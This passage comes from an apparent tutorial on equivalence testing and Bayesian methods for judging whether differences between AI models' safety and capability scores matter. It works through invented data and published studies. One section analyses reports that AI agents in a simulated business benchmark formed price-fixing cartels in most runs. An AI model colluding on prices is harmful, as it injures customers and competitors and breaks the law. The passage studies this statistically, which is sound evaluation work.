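Evaluators should use a noise floor to check whether the test is precise enough for the margin. If the margin is smaller than the noise, they need to collect more data rather than widen the margin. For the invented data, suppose again that 40 percent of the variance of the paired differences comes from randomness in the responses and the judge. Two runs of the same model would then usually differ by less than 0.14 points, so margins of 0.3 and 0.5 are well above the noise. The 0.14 figure doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

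### Why the two directions may need different margins

A deterioration in safety usually deserves a narrower margin than an improvement, because dismissing a real deterioration as negligible may hurt users, while dismissing a real improvement mostly loses the developer some good publicity. In the test on 889 new requests, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used only an upper limit of +3 points. Their method left increases of 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points on three models, and the first two passed.

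The AILuminate bands are also asymmetric. A system with the same rate of violating responses as the reference has to halve that rate to move up from Good to Very Good, but drops to Fair if the rate rises by only 50 percent.

A large improvement can still be a reason to investigate. Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Three of the five larger models in their test gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. These models may be robust, but they may also have misunderstood the altered prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. An evaluator can use a lower limit to decide when to check whether a new model has become safer by becoming less useful.

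For the invented models, an evaluator could reasonably care about a regression of 0.3 points but ignore an improvement of less than 0.5. Developers may do the opposite, announcing an improvement of 0.1 while dismissing a regression of 0.4. Publishing both thresholds in advance makes this harder.

### Margins in recent AI papers

Most of the margins in recent AI papers concern ability rather than harm. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, tested whether an AI agent solves more software problems when it plans first, using a margin of ±10 percentage points. They acknowledge that their archived materials contain no outside rationale for this margin, from either deployment costs or statistical power. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested whether agents still find the right tools when they at first see only short descriptions, and allowed the share found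 to fall by up to 10 points. In their study of reasoning on puzzles, Guo and colleagues used 5 points, which was also their threshold for a "preference effect", so they note that a result within the margin could still be compatible with an effect at that threshold.

| Paper | Outcome | Margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues | Harmful responses | ±3 points | Fixed after two models had run |
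| Guo and colleagues | Puzzle accuracy | ±5 points | Same size as another threshold in the study |
| *PRISM* | Effects of steering a model | ±7 points | A reviewer's suggestion after the results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Software problems solved | ±10 points | Written in the protocol, with no outside rationale |
| Wang | Right tools found | 10 points worse | Specified in advance |

None of these entries mentions how a difference of that size would affect anyone. An unexplained margin is a serious problem only when a different reasonable choice would change the conclusion, so in some cases it hardly matters. Wang's estimate was a gain of 1.4 points, with an interval from 0 to 4.2, so a margin of 1 point would have given the same result as 10. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison had an estimate of −10 points, exactly at the margin, with an interval from about −20 to 0, and would have failed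 at any margin below roughly 18 points.

### Conclusions across a range of margins

All of these justifications involve judgment, so a critic can call any margin arbitrary. The best response is to show the conclusion each margin would lead to. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the smallest margin its data support instead of choosing one.

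For the invented data, the 90 percent interval of −0.47 to +0.07 gives these results:

| Margin (judge points) | New model is no worse by more than the margin | Difference is within the margin in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.1 | Shown | Not shown |
| 0.3 | Shown | Not shown |
| 0.5 | Shown | Shown |

The first conclusion holds for any margin above 0.07, so people can accept it whether they think the right margin is 0.1 or 0.5. The second requires a margin above 0.47, so it holds at 0.5 but not at 0.3.

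Researchers who report the tightest margin still have to decide how large a difference matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which studies the effects of switching to a newer judge model, treats such figures as "exclusion bounds". They rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible. The paper calls a result inconclusive when its bound is wider than any defensible margin, as with one bound of ±0.427.

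Suppose the evaluator in the invented example recorded two margins before the test, 0.5 and 0.3 judge points. The 0.5 margin would suit a mild behavior such as flattery if the release committee had agreed to delay the release only for a rise of at least that size. The 0.3 margin would suit a more harmful behavior if safety training had lowered the average by 3.0 points and the developer had promised to keep at least 90 percent of that reduction.

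Neither margin would be defensible for a behavior as dangerous as helping with weapons. If ten of the old model's 200 responses worsened from 1 to 7, the average would rise by exactly 0.3, but the number of flagged responses would double from 10 to 20. Such a behavior needs a separate, much narrower margin for the rate of severe responses.

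## Showing that two models differ by too little to matter

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says of its image tests that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". This doesn't show that Astra handles hateful requests as safely as GPT-5.6 Sol, because a test that is too small can miss even a large regression.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol responded unsafely to 6 of 200 hateful requests and Astra to 12 of 200. The unsafe rate would double from 3 to 6 percent, but the p-value would be about 0.15 if we treat the two sets of responses as independent. The 95 percent interval for the change would run from −1.1 to +7.1 percentage points. With 1,000 requests and the same rates, the p-value would be about 0.001. So a developer who relies on significance alone can dismiss a regression more easily after a smaller test.

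To rule out a regression that matters, OpenAI would have to choose a margin and show that any regression is smaller. In the invented case, the 90 percent interval ends at +6.4 points, so OpenAI could rule out a rise of 7 points but not one of 5. It would need about 3,600 requests to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rise of 1 point, even if both models truly failed 3 percent of the time.

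OpenAI also writes that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across all safety evaluations. That claim needs evidence that any regression is small, which a non-significant result doesn't provide.

Claims like this are common for compressed language models, which store their weights less precisely so that they are smaller and cheaper to run. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that such a model performs about as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six cited a number from the evaluation itself. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false and thinks several are probably correct, but readers have no standard to check them against.

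### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the models have the same average. TOST starts from the assumption that they differ by at least the margin, and the evaluator needs data that contradict this. With d for the estimated difference, SE for its standard error and m for the margin, the steps are:

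1. Set up two null hypotheses. The lower one is that the true difference is −m or less, so the new model is better by at least the margin. The upper one is that the true difference is +m or more, so the new model is worse by at least the margin.
2. Calculate a statistic for each: (d + m)/SE for the lower null hypothesis and (d − m)/SE for the upper one.
3. Convert each statistic into a one-sided p-value.
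4. Take the larger p-value as the result. If it is below 0.05, the data reject both null hypotheses and the models count as equivalent.

In the invented data, d is −0.20 and SE is 0.160 after accounting for the 40 prompt families. The p-values come from a t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom.

| Margin | Lower statistic | Lower p-value | Upper statistic | Upper p-value | TOST result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
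| 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.034 | −4.38 | below 0.001 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.27 | −3.13 | 0.002 | 0.27 |

The models are equivalent at a margin of 0.5, while the result at 0.3 is inconclusive. What prevents equivalence at 0.3 is the possibility that the new model is better by more than 0.3, which few people would mind. (The 0.034 is not the probability that the models differ by more than 0.5. Calculating that takes a Bayesian analysis.)

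*On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves that TOST doesn't need the stricter threshold that running two tests usually requires. If the models differ by the margin or more, one of the two null hypotheses is true. The evaluator can falsely claim equivalence only by rejecting that hypothesis, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The evaluator must also reject the other hypothesis, which can't make a false claim more likely.

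TOST always gives the same result as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margins. We reject the lower null hypothesis when (d + m)/SE is above a critical value t, which is 1.685 here. Rearranging gives d − t × SE > −m, so the lower end of the interval must be above −m. Similarly, we reject the upper null hypothesis when the upper end, d + t × SE, is below +m. Each test allows a 5 percent error rate, so the interval leaves out 5 percent at each end and covers 90 percent. For the invented data, it runs from −0.47 to +0.07.

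The two margins can also differ. SAS's *TOST Equivalence Test*, part of the manual for a statistics program, defines equivalence with separate lower and upper bounds. An evaluator who cares about regressions of 0.3 or more, but about improvements only if they reach 0.5, would check whether the interval lies between −0.5 and +0.3. It does, so the invented models are equivalent by that standard, provided the evaluator chose the margins before seeing the data.

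### Combining an equivalence test with a test against zero

An evaluator can run both an equivalence test and an ordinary test against zero on the same data, with four possible results. The counts below show how often each result occurred in Singh's data, which contain 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a test of ability. The data come from public records of which questions each model got right, and the counts follow from the totals Singh reports for a margin of 2 percentage points.

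| Different from zero | Within the margin | Interpretation | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | Shown | Any difference is too small to matter | 110 |
| Shown | Shown | Different but equivalent | 11 |
| Shown | Not shown | The models differ, perhaps by enough to matter | 379 |
| Not shown | Not shown | Inconclusive | 1,207 |

About 71 percent of the comparisons (1,207) showed neither a difference nor equivalence. If the evaluators had reported only that the difference was not significant, readers could have counted these inconclusive comparisons, along with the 110 that did show equivalence, as evidence that compression does no harm.

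When the data show a difference but not equivalence, the difference is large enough to matter if the whole 90 percent interval lies beyond the margin. If the interval crosses the margin, the models still differ, but there is not yet enough data to tell whether the difference matters.

Two scores can be "different but equivalent", meaning that the difference between them is real but small. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each model did equally well in both languages, with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 models that could solve a reasonable share of the puzzles passed. On the three tasks with matching puzzles in both languages, four of these models also had a statistically significant gap, but none of the gaps was larger than 4.8 points. A margin of 4 points would have changed the conclusion for at least one of them.

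Results like this become more common as tests grow, because a large enough test can detect differences far smaller than the margin.

Two models can have equivalent averages and still behave differently. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of those the two got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17 percent from wrong to right. In the invented example, the new model scored 7 or more on three prompts where the old one didn't. An equivalence test on the averages could miss a new failure of this kind, so a safety team should read those three responses whatever the test result.

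### Which test supports which claim

Patra and Jha recommend deciding what to claim and then choosing a test that can support it. They distinguish "the effect is too small to matter" from "the effect is exactly zero", and an equivalence test supports only the first claim. For example, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) tests whether AI agents that pass each other their internal memory instead of text are more accurate when they receive the right memory rather than a mismatched one. On medical questions, the interval for the gain ran from −1.34 to +2.14 points, inside the preregistered margin of 2.8. The interval also includes the 0.3-point gain that the system's developers had reported, so the result doesn't refute them.

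Two other tests are useful for comparing models. A non-inferiority test uses only the upper half of TOST and can show that the new model is not worse by more than the margin. A minimum-effect test can show that a difference is larger than the margin. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is smaller than the margin or in the other direction. This table applies each test to the invented data with a margin of 0.3.

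| Claim | Test | What the interval must do | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models differ | Test against zero | 95 percent interval excludes 0 | Not shown |
| The new model is not meaningfully worse | Non-inferiority | 90 percent interval ends below +0.3 | Shown |
| The models are practically the same | Equivalence | 90 percent interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3 | Not shown |
| The new model is meaningfully better | Minimum effect | 90 percent interval ends below −0.3 | Not shown |
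| The new model is meaningfully worse | Minimum effect | 90 percent interval starts above +0.3 | Not shown |

The non-inferiority result is probably the most useful one for a release decision. It has a p-value of 0.002 and holds with the stricter 95 percent interval, which ends at +0.12. The evaluator can say that the new model isn't worse by 0.3 or more on this kind of prompt, but not that it is safer or that the two models are practically the same.

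A developer who wants to advertise a meaningful safety improvement needs the minimum-effect test, which is much harder to pass. With the same standard error, the new model would have had to score at least 0.57 points lower than the old one to pass. A statistically significant difference from zero is weaker evidence, because the true difference could still be close to zero.

The choice of test also determines whether a developer benefits from running fewer prompts. If the developer treats a non-significant regression as no regression, running fewer prompts makes the result look better. In a non-inferiority or equivalence test, it widens the confidence interval and makes the developer less likely to pass.

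### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

Before running the test, an evaluator can calculate how likely it is to show equivalence if the models really are the same. This probability is the test's power. If the true difference is zero, the estimate d varies around zero with standard error SE. TOST succeeds when d is between −(m − 1.645 × SE) and +(m − 1.645 × SE), using the normal distribution for simplicity. The probability of this is

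power = 2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 80 percent power, Φ has to equal 0.90, so m/SE − 1.645 has to be 1.282. The standard error can therefore be at most m/2.926.

In the invented data, the paired differences have a variance of 2.56 and the design effect is 2, so the squared standard error with n prompts is 2 × 2.56/n. Solving for n with a margin of 0.3 gives

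n = 2 × 2.56 × (2.926/0.3)², or about 490 prompts.

That is 98 scenarios with five prompts each, compared with 40 scenarios in the invented test. If the prompts were unrelated, there would be no design effect and about 245 would be enough. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 0.15 would take four times as many.

Even if the models were identical, the existing 200 prompts had less than a 20 percent chance of showing equivalence at a margin of 0.3. At a margin of 0.25 they had no chance, because the 90 percent interval extends 0.27 on either side of the estimate and could not fit within the margin. *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) gives the general formula for the power of TOST and notes that the power falls to zero when the margin is only 1.645 standard errors.

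The calculation changes a lot if the true difference isn't zero. These are approximate numbers of prompts for 80 percent power with a margin of 0.3 and five prompts per scenario:

| True difference | Equivalence test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3,170 | 130 |
| −0.1 | 790 | 200 |
| 0 | 490 | 350 |
| +0.1 | 790 | 790 |

If the new model is slightly safer than the old one, showing that they are equivalent can take more than 20 times as many prompts as showing that the new one is no worse. A developer who only needs to rule out a regression should therefore use a non-inferiority test.

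Showing equivalence within a margin takes only slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. In Miller's example, an evaluator needs 969 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. With the same variance, showing that two equally good models are within 3 points of each other would take about 1,060. Equivalence testing seems to need much more data mainly because evaluators often want to rule out differences much smaller than their tests could detect.

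Singh publishes tables of the number of questions needed to show that a compressed model is equivalent to its original, but the numbers are too low. For 80 percent power, the formula uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282. The smaller value is right for a one-sided test, but an equivalence test can fail in either direction when the true difference is zero. The tables therefore give only about 60 percent power. In Singh's main example, two compressed versions of a model disagreed on 17.7 percent of math questions. Showing that their accuracy is within 2 percentage points would take about 3,800 questions rather than Singh's 2,730, and the actual test had 1,000.

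Correcting the formula makes all the numbers about 38 percent larger. It doesn't affect Singh's finding that, for right-or-wrong scores, the number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree about individual questions, not on how hard the test is. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, needs almost three times as many questions as GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science, because compressed models disagree with their originals more often on MMLU. Evaluators planning a behavioral test would benefit from first running a small pilot to measure how often the two models behave differently on the same prompt.

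### Two equivalence tests of language models

*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* illustrates how much the result can depend on precision. Companies that offer language models over the internet often reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely next words. This could distort measurements of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers tested four models on multiple-choice questions with four options. They ran the models themselves, so they could compare a truncated list of probabilities with a full one.

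The researchers set a margin of 0.02 for the change in calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest change they found was 0.00006, less than 1/300 of the margin, so almost any other margin would have led to the same conclusion. Sneiderman, in an online article that appears to describe the same experiment, reports comparing results from the full list of about 99,000 words with results from lists cut to 12 lengths, from one word to 10,000. All four models passed the equivalence test with p-values below 0.001. Sneiderman warns that cutting the list does cause problems for open-ended text.

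In a harder test from the same audit, the researchers compared three pairs of ways to obtain a model's confidence, using the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They preregistered a margin of 0.015 for the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In the one that changed the model's sampling temperature, the interval excluded zero, so the researchers could tell which way the score moved but not whether the change was large enough to matter.

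A rough calculation suggests why this test had trouble showing equivalence. Even if the average difference were exactly zero, TOST with a margin of 0.015 would pass only if the standard error were below 0.009. With 198 questions, that requires the differences on individual questions to have a standard deviation below about 0.13. The researchers present the result as a measure of how small a difference their test can resolve, which seems right.

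In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) used equivalence tests to compare many models at once. They had 47 people rate, from 1 to 5, how well ten models' answers to 62 questions matched answers written by experts. They then converted the ratings to a "deviation" from 0 to 100 percent, where higher is worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash deviated by 47 and 49 percent, while the other eight models deviated by 77.6 to 80.5 percent.

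Ordinary tests found no significant difference among those eight models, with p-values of 0.24 and 0.27. A nonsignificant result is not evidence of equivalence, so Aledhari and colleagues ran TOST on all 28 pairs with a margin of 5 points, and every pair passed. They also planned to check margins of 3 and 7 points, and 24 of the 28 pairs passed at 3. The check at 7 adds nothing, because any pair that passes at 5 also passes at 7.

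These results can be checked against the published averages for each question. Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.9 points lower than Qwen3-235B, one of the largest gaps among the eight models. The methods section names Welch's t-test, which treats the two models' scores as unrelated. That test gives a 90 percent interval of about −5.1 to −0.6, which extends just beyond an equivalence margin of 5 points. Pairing the scores by question gives −3.7 to −2.1, which is within the margin. The paired analysis is better and supports the paper's conclusion of equivalence, but it also shows that Llama scored lower. The two models are therefore different but equivalent within that margin, not "statistically indistinguishable," the phrase Aledhari and colleagues use for the group.

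There are two other reasons for caution. Aledhari and colleagues call their 5-point margin prespecified, but they justify it by comparing it with the gap of 30 to 48 points they measured between the two groups of models in the same study. The equivalence also applies only to the average over all 62 questions. On the ten questions about safety and ethics, Llama scored 4.0 points lower than Qwen, with a paired interval of about −6.3 to −1.7. Because that interval extends beyond the 5-point margin, the study doesn't show that the two models are equivalent on those questions.

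### Margins found after the fact

An evaluator who didn't choose a margin in advance can still report an exclusion bound, the smallest margin at which TOST would pass. For the invented data, the bound is about 0.47, which rules out a true difference larger than that in either direction, with an error rate of at most 5 percent.

Every data set passes an equivalence test at the bound calculated from it, so if 0.47 is that bound, the two models could not have failed a test of whether they are "equivalent within 0.47". The result also may not hold up in a repeat. If the true difference were exactly −0.20, a second test of the same size would pass at a margin of 0.47 only about half the time.

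In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) acknowledge these objections but still consider the bound more useful than a test at a fixed margin. They argue that if the harm from a regression grows steadily with its size, a decision maker can work out the harm at the bound and be fairly confident that the true harm is no greater. A fixed-margin test is enough only when the harm depends solely on whether the difference exceeds the margin. They think this is rare, because otherwise people would find margins easier to choose.

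This is a good reason to publish the bound, but alongside a margin recorded in advance rather than instead of one.

Another weakness of the ordinary bound is that the evaluator has to fix the confidence level before seeing the data. Someone who calculates bounds at several levels and then reports the most convenient one loses the guarantee. Koobs and Koning solve this problem with e-values. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis and is built so that its average over repeated tests is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It therefore reaches 20 in at most 5 percent of such tests.

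To get a bound from e-values, the evaluator calculates one for every possible margin, testing the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. One of the simplest versions takes the probability density of the observed estimate if the true difference is zero and divides it by the average of its densities if the true difference is at either margin. For the invented data, the e-value at a margin of 0.5 is 5.3, well short of the 20 needed for 95 percent confidence. It reaches 20 at a margin of 0.60, which is therefore the 95 percent bound. The table compares these bounds with the ordinary ones, and the e-value calculations treat the standard error as known.

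| Confidence | Ordinary bound | E-value bound |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 95 percent | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 99 percent | 0.59 | 0.69 |

An evaluator can look at the whole last column before deciding which row to report. If we divide the chance that the reported bound is wrong by the error rate the evaluator claims for it, the result is guaranteed to average at most 1 over many uses. The bound has to be wider to allow this, so the invented models no longer count as equivalent at a margin of 0.5.

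E-values also make it easier to add data later. If the evaluator wrote new, independent scenarios and tested both models on them, the new e-value could be multiplied by the original one. Unlike ordinary tests, some versions stay valid however often the evaluator checks the results and whenever testing stops. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect in which researchers checked for significance 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. This approach gave a false positive in 37.6 percent of the studies, compared with 2.2 percent for a method based on e-values.

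TOST is simpler and gives tighter bounds for a single comparison with a fixed set of prompts and a margin recorded in advance. E-values are more useful when a developer keeps adding scenarios until the result is clear.

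## Estimating the probability that a difference matters

An equivalence test limits how often an evaluator will wrongly call two models practically equivalent, but it doesn't give the probability that a given pair is equivalent. A release committee would usually rather know how likely it is that the new model is worse by enough to matter. Calculating that probability requires a posterior distribution, which depends on a prior as well as the data.

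### Three probabilities from one posterior

The simplest prior is a flat one, which treats every possible difference as equally likely before the test. The posterior then depends only on how well each difference predicts the scores. For the invented data, it is a t distribution with 39 degrees of freedom, centered on the estimate of −0.20 and scaled by the standard error of 0.160. About 89 percent of it lies below zero, which is the probability that the new model's average is lower.

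To judge whether the difference matters, the evaluator divides the posterior at the two margins. The range between them is the region of practical equivalence (ROPE).

| Margin | New model better by more than the margin | Practically equivalent | New model worse by more than the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.002 |

So the new model is probably better, but very probably by less than half a point. If a posterior has no simple formula, software can draw thousands of values from it and the evaluator can count how many fall in each part.

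The outer columns match the p-values from TOST because the prior is flat. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016), a tutorial on comparing machine learning systems, shows that with a suitably chosen prior the posterior has exactly the same shape as the distribution behind an ordinary t-test. The Bayesian analysis therefore extracts no more information from the data. It lets the evaluator read 0.03 as the probability of an improvement of more than half a point, but only if a flat prior is believable. A flat prior treats a change of five points as being as plausible as no change, and few people who have followed several model releases would agree with that.

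### How much the prior matters

An evaluator who has seen earlier releases change this score by less than half a point could reasonably use a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. A colleague who expects the new model to be worse might center the same prior on +0.2. The table's results for these two priors assume that the standard error is known.

| Prior | New model's average is lower | Within 0.3 | Within 0.5 | 95 percent interval |
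|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.97 | −0.52 to +0.12 |
| Centered on 0 | 0.85 | 0.88 | above 0.99 | −0.41 to +0.12 |
| Centered on +0.2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | above 0.99 | −0.35 to +0.18 |

The suspicious prior gives the highest probability of equivalence within a margin of 0.3, because it pulls the estimate of −0.20 toward zero. Under all three priors, the probability that the new model is worse by more than 0.3 is about 0.002 or less, so the choice of prior hardly affects the result that matters most for safety.

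The prior centered on zero puts 95 percent of its probability between −0.49 and +0.49, so an evaluator who used it could declare the models equivalent at a margin of 0.5 without running any prompts. Experience with earlier releases is evidence, but a new model can break the pattern, and evaluators run tests partly to detect when one does. Anyone who uses an informative prior should therefore report the probability inside the ROPE both before and after the test. Here, the data raised the probability of a difference within 0.3 from 0.77 to 0.88, which is modest evidence.

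### Two rules for deciding

The psychologist John Kruschke popularized a decision rule based on the 95 percent highest-density interval (HDI), the shortest interval that contains 95 percent of the posterior. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (Liao, Midya and Berg, 2019) quotes his 2018 version. If the whole HDI lies inside the ROPE, the analyst accepts equivalence. If the whole HDI lies outside the ROPE, the analyst concludes that the difference matters. Otherwise, the analyst remains undecided.

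Benavoli and colleagues instead accept whichever of the three conclusions has a probability above 0.95. If none does, they make no decision.

The two rules give different results for the invented data at a margin of 0.5. The HDI of −0.52 to +0.12 extends 0.02 points below the ROPE, so Kruschke's rule is inconclusive. The probability inside the ROPE is 0.97, so under the second rule we accept equivalence. At a margin of 0.3, both rules are inconclusive.

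With a flat prior and a symmetric posterior, the rules differ only in how much probability they allow beyond the margins. TOST allows up to 5 percent on each side, Benavoli and colleagues allow 5 percent on both sides together, and Kruschke allows 2.5 percent on each side. With the invented data, 3.4 percent of the posterior probability is below −0.5 and almost none is above +0.5, which is too much only for Kruschke's rule. If the estimates stayed the same, 47 scenarios instead of 40 would have satisfied it.

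Liao and colleagues prefer the probability of equivalence because "undecided" can cover very different probabilities. Kruschke's rule gives "undecided" for the invented data at both margins, although the probability is 0.97 at one and 0.73 at the other. Their argument seems right, and evaluators can publish the probabilities whichever rule they use.

The tutorial also justifies the 0.95 threshold in a way that an evaluator can adapt. It assigns a loss of 20 to a wrong conclusion and a loss of 1 to making no decision, so a conclusion is worth drawing when its chance of being wrong is below 1/20. But a safety team wouldn't consider all mistakes equally bad. It might assign a loss of 200 to calling the models equivalent when the new one is worse by more than the margin, and a loss of only 2 when the new one is better by more than the margin. At a margin of 0.3, the expected loss from claiming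 equivalence is 0.27 × 2 + 0.0017 × 200, or about 0.9. That is slightly less than the loss of 1 for not deciding, so this team would treat the models as equivalent, although the probability of equivalence is only 0.73.

Benavoli and colleagues tried their rule on 540 comparisons between pairs of classifiers, programs that sort data into categories. They treated accuracies within 1 percentage point of each other as practically equivalent.

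| Ordinary test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

More than a quarter of the significant results were therefore not shown to be large enough to matter, and only about a fifth of the non-significant ones were good evidence of equivalence. The same tutorial covers a Bayesian signed-rank test. Peña and Herbold (2025) used this test in *SELU* to compare 24 language models on 22 text tasks from software engineering.

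### The average and the next scenario

All the probabilities so far concern the average difference across scenarios. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a multilevel model to predict what will happen on the next data set, which in a behavioral test would be the next scenario.

The probability that a difference is small can be quite different for a single new scenario than for the average. In the invented data, the true differences vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.8. The average difference is within 0.5 points with probability 0.97, but the difference in a single new scenario is within 0.5 points with a probability of only about 0.45. The new model would be worse by more than 0.5 points in about one in five new scenarios. A team that expects users to repeatedly encounter one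 kind of situation should care more about the single-scenario figures than about the average.

The probability this method reports for an outcome can be much higher than the chance of that outcome. The software draws many plausible sets of values for the average and the spread, works out the chance of each of the three outcomes for each set, and records only which outcome was the most likely. An outcome that narrowly beat the other two in every draw would therefore get a reported probability of 1. For the invented data, if we treat the spread of 0.8 as known, the method would report a probability of about 0.83 for equivalence, while the chance that a new scenario's difference is within the margin is 0.45.

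In *Is the Best Better?*, Szymański and Gorman (2020) applied the method to six programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. An earlier study had found one program, the Stanford tagger, significantly more accurate than another, LAPOS. Szymański and Gorman report an 82 percent probability that the two are practically equivalent, which means that equivalence was the most likely outcome in 82 percent of the draws.

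### Price-fixing in 12 runs

Bayesian analysis is especially useful for very small tests, where the usual approximations are unreliable. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents run simulated businesses. In one set of internal simulations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

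If the 13 runs with cartels were distributed at random between the two models, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.0995 (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The difference is therefore not significant by the usual standard.

A Bayesian analysis can start with a uniform prior for each model, which treats every cartel rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. This prior is the beta distribution Beta(1, 1). To update it, the analyst adds the number of runs with cartels to the first parameter and the number without them to the second. The posteriors are Beta(10, 4) for Fable and Beta(5, 9) for Opus. The analyst then draws a rate from each posterior, subtracts one from the other, and repeats this many times.

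Fable's rate is higher with probability 0.98, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from less than 1 to about 67 percentage points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. With an illustrative margin of 10 points, Fable is worse by more than the margin with probability 0.93, and the models are practically equivalent with probability 0.07.

The p-value of 0.10 and the probability of 0.98 come from closely related calculations, although they seem to conflict. Fisher's p-value counts uneven splits in both directions, and counting only those in which Fable forms more cartels halves it to 0.05. The rest of the gap comes from the prior. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, cite Patricia Altham's 1969 proof that the one-sided test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with a pair of extreme priors. Here, the analysis would start from the assumption that Fable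 almost never forms cartels and Opus almost always does. Even then, the probability that Fable's rate is higher, given the data, is 0.95.

Other priors give these results:

| Prior | Fable's rate is higher | Higher by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform for both models | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Both probably near 50 percent, Beta(6, 6) | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Opus probably low, Beta(1, 3), and Fable uniform | 0.99 | 0.96 |
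| The extreme priors equivalent to Fisher's test | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The third row has some basis. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, an earlier post by the company, reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than previous Claude models. But an analyst would first have to check that this observation didn't come from the same 12 runs, to avoid counting them twice. The second row is for someone who thinks closely related models probably behave alike in the same simulation.

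Fable probably forms more cartels in these simulations under any of these priors. However, with only 12 runs per model, the probability that the difference exceeds 10 points ranges from 0.78 to 0.96 depending on the prior, which could easily change a decision.

None of this explains why the rates differ. According to Andon Labs, Fable sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus did, so it had many more opportunities to propose a cartel. Email volume doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable. The company cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. In a separate head-to-head test, only Fable initiated price collusion, but that test had just five runs, so Andon Labs ran 24 more.

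If the 12 runs used only a few different simulated markets, the probability for business situations in general would also be lower than 0.98.

### Why overlapping intervals don't show equivalence

People often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap, which can mislead because the bars can overlap even when one model's rate is very likely higher. With uniform priors, the 95 percent interval for the cartel rate is 46 to 91 percent for Fable and 14 to 61 percent for Opus. These intervals overlap between 46 and 61 percent, but the probability that Fable's rate is higher is 0.98.

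For the two rates to be equal, Fable's would have to be near the bottom of its interval and Opus's near the top of its own. Each is fairly unlikely, and both together are much less likely. When two independent estimates have the same standard error, their difference is statistically significant once they are 2.8 standard errors apart, but their 95 percent intervals overlap until they are 3.9 apart.

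Overlap is even worse as evidence of equivalence, because an evaluator can get more of it by collecting less data. In the invented example, the separate intervals for the average scores, after accounting for prompt families, are about 1.90 to 2.70 for the old model and 1.71 to 2.49 for the new one. They overlap for most of their length, but an improvement of half a point is still possible. With 10 scenarios instead of 40, the intervals would overlap more because they would be wider, and larger differences would be possible. Separate intervals also don't account for both models answering the same prompts. The evaluator needs the interval or posterior for the difference itself, and a margin to compare it with.

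A related mistake is to base the ROPE on the width of a confidence interval, which also rewards small tests. Szymański and Gorman did this to make their results comparable with the earlier study, and their ROPE was 2 to 3 percentage points wide for some measures and 0.2 points wide for another. But they think a ROPE is much more useful when it is easy to understand, and they recommend basing it on how much human annotators disagree or how many errors a later application can tolerate. Corani and colleagues say that no ROPE limits are uniquely correct and suggest showing the results for several widths.

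### Normal approximations in small tests

Many evaluators would have analyzed the 12 runs with the usual formula for the difference between two rates instead of Fisher's test or a beta distribution. The formula assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large samples because of the central limit theorem. For the cartels, it gives an interval of 5 to 78 percentage points and a p-value of 0.02, so the difference is significant by this method but not by Fisher's test.

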